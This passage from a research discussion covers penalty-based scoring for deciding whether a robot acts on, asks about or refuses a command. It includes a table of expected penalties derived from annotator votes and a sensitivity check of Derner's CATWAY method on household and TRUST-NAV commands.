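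Scores can also reflect the consequences of a wrong guess, as Derner's penalties do. His scoring needs a fixed label for each command, but the spread of annotators' answers could easily replace that label. Suppose nine people judge whether a command is clear or ambiguous, and their votes serve as probabilities. With his penalties of 5 for acting on an ambiguous command and 1 for asking about a clear one, the expected penalties are as follows.

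| Annotators who call the command ambiguous | Expected penalty for acting | Expected penalty for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 2 of 9 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| 5 of 9 | 2.78 | 0.44 |

With two of nine votes for "ambiguous", the majority label would be "clear" and asking a question would count as an error, even though asking has the lower expected penalty. Ambi3D would most likely have dropped this command, because three annotators drawn from such a group would usually either disagree or all call it clear.

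Someone has to choose the penalties in this kind of scoring. Derner tried ten alternatives to his own. On household commands, CATWAY, his method for choosing between acting, asking and refusing, still had a lower average penalty than three simpler approaches in at least 17 of 18 comparisons. The choice mattered more on the TRUST-NAV commands, where his method had the lower average penalty in only eight of 18 comparisons when he halved the penalties for asking. He set all of these values himself, but suggests that operators of real robots should supply them.
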